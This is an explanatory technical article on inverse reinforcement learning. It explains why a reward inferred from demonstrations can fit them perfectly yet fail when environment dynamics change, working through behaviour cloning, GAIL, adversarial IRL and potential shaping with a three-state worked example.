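# Reward recovery and trajectory fitting: why a reward that explains demonstrations can fail when the environment's dynamics change

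## Demonstrations, rewards and environment dynamics

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each choice in each situation. The learner watches an expert perform a task and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect as much reward as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds the behaviour. IRL is appealing largely because writing a good reward function is hard for most real tasks, while demonstrating the task well is often easy. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a human operator's recorded flights.

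Inferring an expert's reward in one environment is also appealing because the reward could be reused to train a new agent in another, where the same actions have different effects. In practice this can fail badly, even when the inferred reward accounts for every demonstration perfectly.

### One route, two cars

A commuter who drives the same route every day in a small hatchback has to drive it one morning in a loaded van. The state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, such as position, speed and the colour of the light ahead. An action is what the driver does with the pedals and the wheel. The dynamics, written T(s′|s,a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Pressing the brake halfway at a certain distance from the light stops the hatchback before the line, but probably stops the van past it.

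The reward R(s,a) is the number the commuter earns for taking action a in state s. Here it stands for what the commuter cares about, such as arriving soon and not running red lights. Changing cars changes the dynamics but not the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) motivates the problem with a similar case, in which drivers give demonstrations on a closed test track and the learned controller then has to drive on city streets. The track is the source environment and the streets are the target environment. They have the same reward but different dynamics.

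A policy π(a|s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

return = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. The remaining definitions, in the form that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, all concern expected returns. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards, which works out as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

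Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (average of V(s′), weighted by T(s′|s,a))

The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. For an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

Q depends on T, so the advantage does too. In the hatchback, waiting one more second before braking makes almost no difference, so the advantage of waiting is barely below zero. In the van, the same delay may mean running a red light, so the advantage is strongly negative. The advantages have changed even though the commuter's preferences are the same. This causes much of the trouble with reusing rewards, because behaviour reveals advantages far more directly than it reveals rewards.

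### Why anyone expects a reward to transfer

In 1998, in one of the field's founding papers, Stuart Russell argued that rewards transfer to new environments better than policies do. As Arora and Doshi report his argument, even a slight change in the environment, such as a bit more noise in the transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward remains as good as before. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell wrote a sentence that is still cited, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, which says that the reward, rather than a policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task.

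*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this idea to the Lucas critique, which economists have known since the 1970s. The critique holds that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a model built from observed decision rules will fail to predict the effect of a new policy. To forecast behaviour under changed conditions, an economist needs to know what people's decisions were meant to achieve.

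All of this seems right for the commuter's true reward. Someone who knew exactly how the commuter trades off minutes against red lights could train a sensible van-driving policy from scratch. But IRL produces a reward that fits the demonstrations, and that reward may not be close to the true one.

Suppose every action in every state earns 5 points. Every policy then has the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the commuter's. A constant reward therefore fits any demonstrations and carries no information about driving. This makes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) severely ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Another reward that fits gives one point for whichever action the commuter took in each state and nothing for any other. The commuter's policy is the only optimal one under that reward, so the reward looks like a much better fit than the constant,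 but it only records the commuter's habits. When the commuter switches from the hatchback to the van, it still rewards braking at the hatchback's distance.

In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell name "degeneracy", the existence of a large set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal, as a key issue. Their heuristic is to pick, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This rules out the constant reward but gives no particular reason to think that the chosen reward is the expert's. Collecting more demonstrations does not help either because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, no amount of behaviour can distinguish two rewards that induce exactly the same behaviour.

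### The soft-optimal expert

Most later work makes the problem more tractable by changing the model of the expert. A perfectly optimal driver takes the best action every time, so an observer learns which action is best and nothing about the margin. A soft-optimal expert instead maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, a payment for keeping some randomness in the choice of action. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), so it is zero for a driver who always does the same thing and largest for one who picks uniformly at random. With λ for the weight on the bonus (often called the temperature), the resulting policy has a simple form:

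π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / (sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s,b)/λ))

The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The Q here is the soft Q-function, which counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. One computes it by the same recursion as before, with the value of a state now given by

V(s) = λ log (sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s,b)/λ))

which is a smoothed version of taking the maximum. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive these formulas from scratch.

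Suppose the commuter can brake or coast, and the soft Q-value of braking is higher by 1. The commuter then brakes about 73% of the time at λ = 1 and about 88% of the time at λ = 0.5. As λ shrinks towards zero, the commuter's behaviour approaches that of an ordinary optimal driver.

This helps in two ways. No action has probability zero, so a demonstration containing the odd mistake is merely unlikely under the model, and a learner can still compute how likely. That matters a lot with human experts, who make mistakes constantly. The other benefit is that the observer can now run the formula backwards. Rearranging it gives

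λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

so the frequencies reveal the soft advantage of every action, margins included. From the 73–27 split the observer recovers the difference of 1 between braking and coasting, where the perfectly optimal driver would have revealed only that braking is no worse.

A constant reward no longer explains most behaviour. If every state offers the same number of actions, a soft-optimal driver with a constant reward picks actions uniformly at random, which real drivers don't do. Some ambiguity remains, however. Cao and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of a soft-optimal policy leaves one free number per state in the reward, which is closely related to potential shaping. The reduction in ambiguity also depends entirely on assuming that the expert is soft-optimal, and the learner usually has to take the expert's temperature as known.

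### Two goals

This model allows two precise but quite different definitions of an IRL method's goal.

One goal is trajectory fitting, which means finding a policy or a reward that reproduces or explains the demonstrated behaviour in the source environment. In the standard algorithm that Gleave and Toyer describe, the learner starts with a guess at the reward, written as a weighted sum of features such as minutes spent and hard stops. It computes the soft-optimal policy for that guess and compares the policy's average total for each feature over a trip with the expert's. If the policy makes three hard stops per trip and the commuter makes one, the learner lowers the weight on hard stops. It repeats these steps until the totals match. Gleave and Toyer show that, for rewards of this form and with enough demonstrations, each step also moves the weights in the direction that raises the likelihood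 of the demonstrations, so the same procedure both matches behaviour and maximises likelihood.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features used in trajectory fitting, a policy that matches the expert's feature totals is guaranteed to earn the expert's return, whatever the weights are. This guarantee covers only the source environment, because the learner computed those totals under the source dynamics.

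The other goal, reward recovery, is to find a reward close enough to the expert's that optimising it also works in other environments. Re-optimisation tests this by training a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, under the target environment's dynamics. Regret measures the true return lost by following that policy instead of the best one available in the same environment.

An extreme example of the gap between fitting demonstrations and recovering the reward uses a construction from *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026). For any policy π, we can define a reward equal to λ log π(a|s), and the soft-optimal policy for this reward is π itself. To check this, we can suppose that every state has soft value zero. Then the Q-value of each action is just its reward, so the exponentials in the formula for V become the probabilities π(a|s). These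 sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, as supposed. Anyone who has copied the commuter's policy can therefore rewrite it as a reward that fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the copy did.

That calculation does not depend on the dynamics, because the future has zero value in every state the action could lead to. Re-optimising this reward in the van therefore gives back exactly the hatchback policy. The reward fits the demonstrated trajectories perfectly, but it is no more useful for driving a van than the copied policy was.

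A better fit to the demonstrations is weak evidence of a better reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure fit by the divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, and measure the error in the reward's parameters separately. They prove that both shrink in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, but their measure of parameter error gives no weight to changes in the reward that the source environment cannot reveal. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that no number of trajectories under the same dynamics will estimate those parts of the reward.

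### What "transferable" means

Comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number would be a poor test of recovery. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, leaves an ordinary optimal driver's choices unchanged, while two rewards that agree nearly everywhere can produce very different behaviour if they disagree at one crucial junction. What matters is the loss in return. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their definition on that. Write J(π; R, T) for the expected discounted return of policy π under reward R and dynamics T, including the entropy bonus, and π*(R, T) for the policy that maximises it. A learned reward R̂ is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, for every T in the set,

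J(π*(R, T); R, T) − J(π*(R̂, T); R, T) ≤ ε

where R is the expert's true reward. In words: train on the learned reward in the new environment, score the result with the true reward, and compare it with the best score possible there. The gap must be at most ε in every environment in the set, so one bad environment is enough to fail. With ε = 0 the reward is exactly transferable, which the two authors regard as unrealistic when the expert data are finite.

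The loss in this definition includes the entropy bonus, so it differs a little from regret in plain return. Transferability is a property of a reward together with a set of dynamics. A reward could be transferable to other hatchbacks but useless for vans, so calling it "transferable" means very little unless the set is specified.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, a reward learned under one dynamics need not have the same optimal policies as the true reward under another, even when the two dynamics are almost the same. This seems to conflict with a theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), which gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert does transfer to slightly altered dynamics. But the two results use different criteria. The first concerns which policies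 are optimal and a normalised distance between rewards, while the second allows a loss of up to ε. A small change in dynamics may well do little harm, but the theorem's conditions have to be checked.

The gap also appears in experiments by Villin and colleagues, who generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. In one version, the ten training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. A reward learned from one of them lost about 0.18, compared with about 0.03 for a reward learned by cycling through all ten. When the ten were equivalent, meaning that a reward learned in any of them transfers perfectly to the others, the methods performed about equally well on those ten, and copying the expert remained competitive with learning a reward.

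## When copying the expert is enough and when a reward is needed

Copying behaviour is usually easier than recovering a reward, so it makes sense to ask first whether copying is enough. That depends mainly on whether the dynamics will change, and on how much access the learner has to the target environment before it has to perform there. For example, a learner that will only ever drive one hatchback doesn't need a reward that also works in a van.

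### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with each state as the input and the action the expert took in it as the target. For the commuter, a neural network would learn to predict the pedal and steering wheel positions from the traffic situation. This requires no reward, no model of the dynamics and no practice on the road.

The main weakness of cloning is compounding error. If the cloned policy brakes slightly late, the car ends up in a state that the commuter rarely visited. The policy was trained on fewer examples of that state, so its next error is likely to be larger. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) say this is why cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data.

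The problem can be severe even when source and target are identical. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, and the learner does not know the dynamics, small errors can grow exponentially over time. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert whose policy stabilises that system but not the other. The learner has too little data to tell which system it is in, so any learner that imitates closely will destabilise one of them.

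That is a worst case, and cloning often works well. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes cloning's guarantees under shared dynamics as strong, and cites recent theory showing that in some settings the error bounds do not get worse as the task gets longer.

### Matching features

Cloning copies what the expert does at each step. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead match feature totals, like the algorithm that Gleave and Toyer describe, and bound the loss when the match is inexact. They write the true reward as R(s) = w·φ(s), where each feature in φ lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights w sum to at most 1. If μ(π) is the list of expected discounted feature totals under policy π, the expected return of π is w·μ(π). The learner can estimate the expert's totals, μ_E, from the demonstrations.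 If it finds a policy π whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the weight vector has length at most 1. Suppose the commuter's totals are 2.0 for hard braking and 0.5 for red lights, and the learner's are 2.3 and 0.1. The distance between them is 0.5, so the learner's return is within 0.5 of the commuter's whatever the commuter's weights are, and whether or not the commuter drives optimally.

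The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin. It then trains an optimal policy on those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert's feature totals to within ε. Abbeel and Ng also give a number of demonstrations that is sufficient for this. For 15 features, γ = 0.9 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, their formula gives about 19,000 trajectories for 95% confidence, but their experiments needed far fewer.

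In one of those experiments, an author drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style at least qualitatively. In the "nice" style, the driver preferred the right lane, then the middle, then the left. The learned policy spent 60% of its time in the right lane, 23% in the middle and 9% in the left, against 60%, 20% and 13% for the driver. But the learned weights for the middle and left lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077, so they barely reflected the driver's preference between the two. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantees depend on matching the feature totals, not on recovering the true reward.

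### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Feature matching can fail when the features leave out something the expert cares about. Ho and Ermon avoid this by matching the occupancy measure ρ(s,a), which is the expected discounted number of times a policy visits state s and takes action a there. The expected return is the sum of ρ(s,a)R(s,a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward.

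Ho and Ermon prove that fitting an unrestricted reward by maximum-entropy IRL, and then training a policy on it in the same environment, produces exactly the expert's occupancy measure. So they skip the reward. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two networks in alternation:

- A discriminator D(s,a) learns to estimate the probability that a given state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round, which changes nothing important.)
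- The policy practises in the environment and earns −log(1 − D(s,a)) at each step, so it gains by behaving in ways that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and ρ_π the learner's. When the learner has matched the expert, the two are equal and D is one half everywhere. The policy then earns log 2, about 0.69, for every action in every state. This is a constant reward, so there is nothing in it to reuse. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, and the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) declines to class GAIL fully as IRL for the same reason. In practice, training stops short of the optimum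 and the discriminator is not perfectly flat. But whatever variation is left reflects the difference between the expert and the last version of the learner, which is not what a new agent in a van needs.

GAIL imitated the expert very well when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the Humanoid task, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm-control task. GAIL also needs a lot of practice in the environment, about as much as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

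### If the dynamics stay fixed

Ho and Ermon ask why anyone who wants to act like the expert should learn a reward first. I think it is hard to give a good reason if the dynamics will stay the same.

A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure earns the same return as the expert under every reward that fits the demonstrations, including the true one. The ambiguity that makes IRL ill-posed therefore does no harm, because nobody has to choose between those rewards. Learning a reward adds another possible source of error and, in many IRL algorithms, requires a full round of reinforcement learning at every step. Copying can sometimes work better even when the dynamics change. In one 2026 experiment, a cloned policy outperformed a reward learned in a single environment.

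The standard benchmarks fit this view. Fu and colleagues compared GAIL with their own method, adversarial IRL, which builds the discriminator so that a reward can be read off it:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's policy and f is the learned reward. This discriminator also ends up at one half everywhere, but f must equal log π_E(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's policy, rather than a constant. Each method received 50 demonstrations, and the scores below are mean true returns over five runs in the environment where the expert demonstrated.

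| | Ant | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1537.9 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | 1358.7 | 1642.8 |
| Adversarial IRL | 1238.6 | 1839.8 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | 1089.3 | 891.9 |
| Random policy | −108.1 | −988.4 |

GAIL scores higher on Ant and adversarial IRL on Half-Cheetah, and Fu and colleagues call the overall difference negligible. They took this as good news for IRL, which had a reputation for being less efficient than direct imitation. But the benchmark, which they say amounts in a sense to "testing on the training set", cannot distinguish trajectory fitting from reward recovery. In theory, the unrestricted version of adversarial IRL learns the log-policy reward, which in the van only reproduces the hatchback policy, yet this version matched the expert's score on Half-Cheetah. The version with a state-only reward, which depends on the current state and not on the action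 or next state, did much worse on the benchmark, but it was the one that worked when Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics.

### Where the guarantee stops

A cloned policy can do arbitrarily badly when the dynamics change, even with infinite data. Goel and colleagues explain that the policy may reach states in the target environment that the expert never visited in the source environment, and the demonstrations contain no information about what to do there. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) reports consistently poor results for cloning on simulated robots whose limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the expert's.

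With feature matching or GAIL, the learner can practise in the van to try to match the state visits from the hatchback, but the van may be unable to produce them. Suppose that braking at a certain point always stops the hatchback before the line but stops the van in time only 80% of the time, and that coasting never stops the van in time. To stop before the line as often as the commuter does, the van's driver would have to brake with probability 1.25, which is impossible.

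*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a system of linear equations whose unknowns are the action probabilities, and states that a match exists exactly when the system has a solution. But this condition doesn't require the probabilities to be nonnegative. In the van, the equations have a solution with 1.25 for braking and −0.25 for coasting, which no policy can follow. So a match is impossible if the equations have no solution, but may still be impossible if they have one.

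Even when the learner can match the expert's state visits, matching them can be the wrong aim. In an example from Viano and colleagues, an agent chooses once between an action that leads to a good state, worth 1 per step forever, and an action that leads to a bad state, worth −1 per step. Suppose the good action leads to the bad state by accident 5% of the time in the expert's environment, but never in the learner's. To match the expert's state visits, the learner has to choose the bad action on purpose 5% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its expected return is then 8.1, whereas always choosing the good action would give 9.

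Imitation can still work when the learner cannot match the expert exactly. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) used a cheetah expert with a halved torso and an ant expert with two disabled legs, while the learner's data came from differently built bodies. One occupancy-matching method levelled off well below the expert on the cheetah, and another learned no working policy on either task. A method that scored trajectories by their similarity to the expert's came close to expert performance on both. Another approach drops the demonstrations that the learner cannot follow. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a method by Cao and Sadigh that flags transitions the learner's body cannot reproduce, but notes that the model it relies on can be difficult to learn.

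### Making the policy robust, or adapting it

An imitation method can also account for the change in dynamics directly, as a middle option between copying the expert as is and recovering a reward for reuse. Such methods differ mostly in what they require from the target environment.

Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst move. Together, the learner and opponent must match the expert's state visits. In the example above, an opponent with a 5% chance of control produces the slips, so the learner's own policy can always choose the good action, and the loss disappears. In gridworld experiments, this method beat standard maximum-entropy IRL when the mismatch was large and sometimes did slightly worse when it was small. The learner must be able to practise in its own environment, and someone must guess the size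 of the mismatch. If the guess is too low, performance falls roughly as it does without the opponent, and if it is too high, the policy becomes overcautious.

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) trains one policy to imitate experts from several environments. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the experts came from only two settings, with gravity at 50% and 150% of normal, and the policy was tested at 5% steps in between. The policy's worst return was 2332, against 649 for cloning and 959 for the better of two GAIL variants, all given demonstrations from the same two settings. The method needs no demonstrations from the target environment, but it does require knowing what will vary and by roughly how much, as well as an expert and practice time in each sampled environment.

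Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, need demonstrations from only one source environment, but the learner practises in the target. They add a correction to the adversarial reward:

log D − log(1 − D) + η × (log T_source(s′|s,a) − log T_target(s′|s,a))

Two extra classifiers estimate the term in brackets, and η sets its weight. The correction penalises transitions that are more likely in the target than in the source, which steers the learner towards behaviour that would also have worked for the expert. With 40 demonstrations from an intact ant, the method outperformed cloning and several versions of adversarial IRL on ants with one or two crippled legs, by a larger margin with two. The method assumes that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. Its theoretical guarantee covers the learned policy's behaviour in the source,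 so the evidence for good returns in the target comes from the experiments.

A more cautious option is to let the policy stop. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues keeps a small set of alternative policies that fit the demonstrations equally well, and halts as soon as any of them would take a different action from the policy in use. It needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the target, but not of the expert's actions there. It guarantees that the policy will rarely stop in the source and will have low regret in the target until it stops. The regret does not count any harm from stopping, which is reasonable for a car that can pull over but less so for one in the middle of a junction.

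### Which conditions favour which choice

When the dynamics stay the same and there are plenty of demonstrations, cloning is the natural first choice, especially if practice is hard to arrange or dangerous. When there are few demonstrations and practice is easy to arrange, feature matching or GAIL is likely to do better. Feature matching is the more attractive of the two if somebody can list what the expert cares about; otherwise GAIL is.

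If the dynamics will change within a range that the designers can sample or bound, robust imitation may be enough. The case for it is strongest when a good policy in the target environment resembles the expert's, as when a hatchback carries an extra passenger. Dynamics-adapted imitation suits a single known target where the learner can practise, but each new target requires imitating the original demonstrations again.

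A reward is most useful when good behaviour in the target is unlike anything the expert did. A van driver may need to start braking a hundred metres earlier or take another route, and an objective based on matching the hatchback's trajectories would penalise both. A reward is also useful when there will be many targets, or when nobody knows at the time of the demonstrations what they will be. The reward must still transfer to those targets, and even the expert's true reward is not enough unless someone can train a policy in each target or in a good enough simulation.

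## How a reward can fit every demonstration and still give the wrong policy

A reward can fit unlimited demonstrations exactly and still fail under new dynamics. A three-state environment shows this and is small enough to work through by hand. Fu and colleagues use almost the same environment in one of their proofs, but without discounting.

### A three-state example

The states are S, A and B. In S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. A and B each have one action, which leads back to S. The agent earns +1 on leaving A, −1 on leaving B and nothing in S. The discount factor is 0.9.

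An agent that starts in S and always chooses a earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Each trip round the loop is worth 0.9 at the moment it starts, and a new trip starts every two steps, so the return is

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.81² + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74

An agent that always chooses b gets −4.74.

The expert is soft-optimal with temperature 1. Its soft value is 1 + 0.9V(S) in A and −1 + 0.9V(S) in B, a difference of 2. One step earlier, the discount factor of 0.9 reduces this difference to 1.8, so the Q-value of a is 1.8 higher than that of b. The expert therefore chooses a with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.8) = 0.858.

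Suppose that a learner watches this expert for as long as it likes and returns the fitted reward in the right-hand column.

| Step | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a in S | 0 | +0.9 |
| Action b in S | 0 | −0.9 |
| Leaving A | +1 | 0 |
| Leaving B | −1 | 0 |

Under the fitted reward, states A and B have equal value, but action a gives 1.8 more immediate reward than b. The Q-values in S again differ by 1.8, so the soft-optimal policy again chooses a with probability 0.858. The loop through A now gives 0.9 immediately and nothing on the way back, so its value is also 4.74. In this environment, the fitted reward therefore works as well as the true one.

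In the target environment, the effects of a and b are swapped, so a leads to B and b leads to A. The best policy is now to choose b every time, for a true return of 4.74. But the fitted reward still gives 0.9 for choosing a in S, wherever a leads, so the policy that maximizes it keeps choosing a, for a true return of −4.74. The regret is 9.47, the largest possible in this environment. Under the fitted reward, that policy's return is +4.74, so nothing during training would look wrong.

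A soft-optimal learner does only slightly better. It still chooses action *a* 85.8% of the time, and its true return, including the entropy bonus, is −1.24, compared with a best possible 5.54. The fitted reward is ε-transferable to the swapped environment, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define the term, only if ε is at least 6.79.

### What the expert's choices determine

If the reward may depend on the state and the action, it consists of four numbers here, one for each row of the table. The expert's behaviour gives one equation:

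R(S,a) + 0.9R(A) − R(S,b) − 0.9R(B) = 1.8

The solutions of this equation form the feasible set, which contains every reward that would make the observed behaviour soft-optimal in the source environment. Choosing a solution means choosing three free numbers, one per state, which is consistent with Cao and colleagues' theorem.

In S, a gives x more reward than b, and leaving A gives y more reward than leaving B. The expert reveals that x + 0.9y = 1.8. After the swap, the right choice in S depends on x − 0.9y, which that equation leaves unconstrained. This value is −1.8 under the true reward (x = 0, y = 2), so b is better, but it is +1.8 under the fitted reward (x = 1.8, y = 0), so a looks better. An expert demonstrating in the swapped environment would reveal x − 0.9y, and the two equations would determine x and y. This is a small example of the result, which Villin and colleagues build on,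 that rewards can transfer when the expert demonstrates under sufficiently different dynamics.

The fitted reward in the example follows from a standard normalisation. Hao and colleagues point out that a learner has to fix a normalisation before it can transfer anything, because source behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that depend on the state. In their general form, the learner chooses an anchor policy and specifies the average reward that this policy earns in each state. One of the usual choices they list is to make the rewards in each state sum to zero over the actions. In the example, this sets the rewards for leaving A and B to zero, since each has only one action, and sets the two rewards in S, which differ by 1.8, to +0.9 and −0.9.

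This convention is harmless in the source environment, but in the target it amounts to a claim about what the expert cares about, and here that claim is false. Hao and colleagues take the normalisation as given and study how errors in estimating the normalised reward carry over to the target. Their guarantees don't help if the true reward doesn't satisfy the normalisation.

### Potential shaping

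The relation between the two rewards in the table has a general form. A potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current one:

R̂(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a reward generated by a potential never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential. They were studying the extra rewards that engineers often add to guide a learning agent, not IRL, and they traced some well-known bugs to extra rewards that no potential could generate.

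The proof is a telescoping sum. Over the first n steps of a trajectory, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. With finitely many states, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

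Shaping also leaves a soft-optimal agent's action probabilities unchanged. Skalse and colleagues show that it lowers the soft Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s). Because this shift is the same for all actions, it cancels out of the formula for the policy.

In the example, the potentials are Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. Stepping from S to A adds 0.9 × 1 to the reward, and leaving A subtracts 1, which lowers the reward for that step from +1 to 0. Because Φ(S) is zero, returns from S are the same under both rewards. Starting from A, the loop's true return is 5.26 and its fitted return is 4.26, a difference of Φ(A).

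Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one assumes more about the environment, any transformation of the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Potential shaping is therefore about as harmless as an ambiguity can be, so it is odd that so much of the IRL literature blames it for failures of transfer.

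### When shaping does harm

The telescoping sum uses only the states the agent passes through. It contains no transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics, as long as the reward is computed from the actual next state.

Written that way, the shaped reward in the example gives +0.9 for a step from S to A and −0.9 for a step from S to B. After the swap, action a leads to B and gets −0.9, while action b leads to A and gets +0.9. An agent trained on this reward chooses b and receives the full 4.74.

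The table instead pays +0.9 for choosing a. In the source environment this is the same thing, because a always leads to A. A reward function that takes only the state and the action as inputs has to express shaping like this, with the next state replaced by an average under the source dynamics:

R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (average of Φ(s′) under T_source) − Φ(s)

In the target environment, harmless shaping would have used the average under T_target. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

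error(s,a) = γ × (average of Φ(s′) under T_source − average of Φ(s′) under T_target)

Training on R̂ in the target is equivalent to training on the true reward plus this error. In the example, the error is 0.9 × (1 − (−1)) = 1.8 for action a and −1.8 for b. After the swap, the true value of a trip is −0.9 if it starts with a and +0.9 if it starts with b. Adding the errors gives +0.9 and −0.9, so the agent picks a, the worse action.

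By this formula, the error is zero for any action that has the same effects in both environments, and for any action whose old and new destinations have the same average potential. Fu and colleagues describe the failure for deterministic dynamics, where each action leads to a single state and the average is that state's potential. To remedy it, they made the reward depend only on the state, so that it could not encode where an action led in the old environment.

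Shaping on the actual next state is harmless except when the discount changes. Suppose Φ(A) is −20 and the other potentials are zero. The shaped reward is −18 for stepping from S to A and +21 for leaving A. At the original discount, the trip has the correct return, −18 + 0.9 × 21 = 0.9. At a discount of 0.8, its return is −1.2, which is worse than the −0.8 for going through B, so the agent switches to b although the dynamics have not changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that any change of discount, however small, allows such failures unless actions have no influence on the next state.

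### Why adversarial learners end up with the advantage

Of all the rewards in the feasible set, unrestricted adversarial IRL converges on one that is useless for transfer. The reason lies in the form of its discriminator, exp(f)/(exp(f) + π), where f is the learned reward and π the learner's current policy. As with GAIL, the best discriminator against a given policy is the ratio of occupancy measures ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for f gives

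f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a))

The policy's reward at each step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The second term is, on average, an entropy bonus at temperature 1, so the policy is soft-optimal for the reward f.

Training converges when the learner behaves like the expert. The two occupancy measures are then equal, so the second logarithm is zero and f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s), the log-probability of the expert's action. For a soft-optimal expert with temperature 1, this log-probability equals the soft advantage Q(s,a) − V(s).

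In the example, f is −0.153 for a in S, −1.953 for b in S, and 0 for leaving A or B. These values are the fitted rewards from the table with 1.053 subtracted from both actions in S. They also equal the true reward after potential shaping, where the potential is the expert's soft value function and next states are averaged under the source dynamics. In general, the advantage includes the average value of the states each action led to under the source dynamics, and that average changes when the dynamics change.

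An unrestricted adversarial learner that trains to convergence cannot return the true reward here. At convergence, exp(f) must equal the expert's action probabilities, so it must sum to 1 over the actions in every state. With the true reward as f, the sum is 2 in S and 2.72 in A. A discriminator built on the true reward would therefore not be optimal, and training would move away from it, even though that reward explains the expert perfectly.

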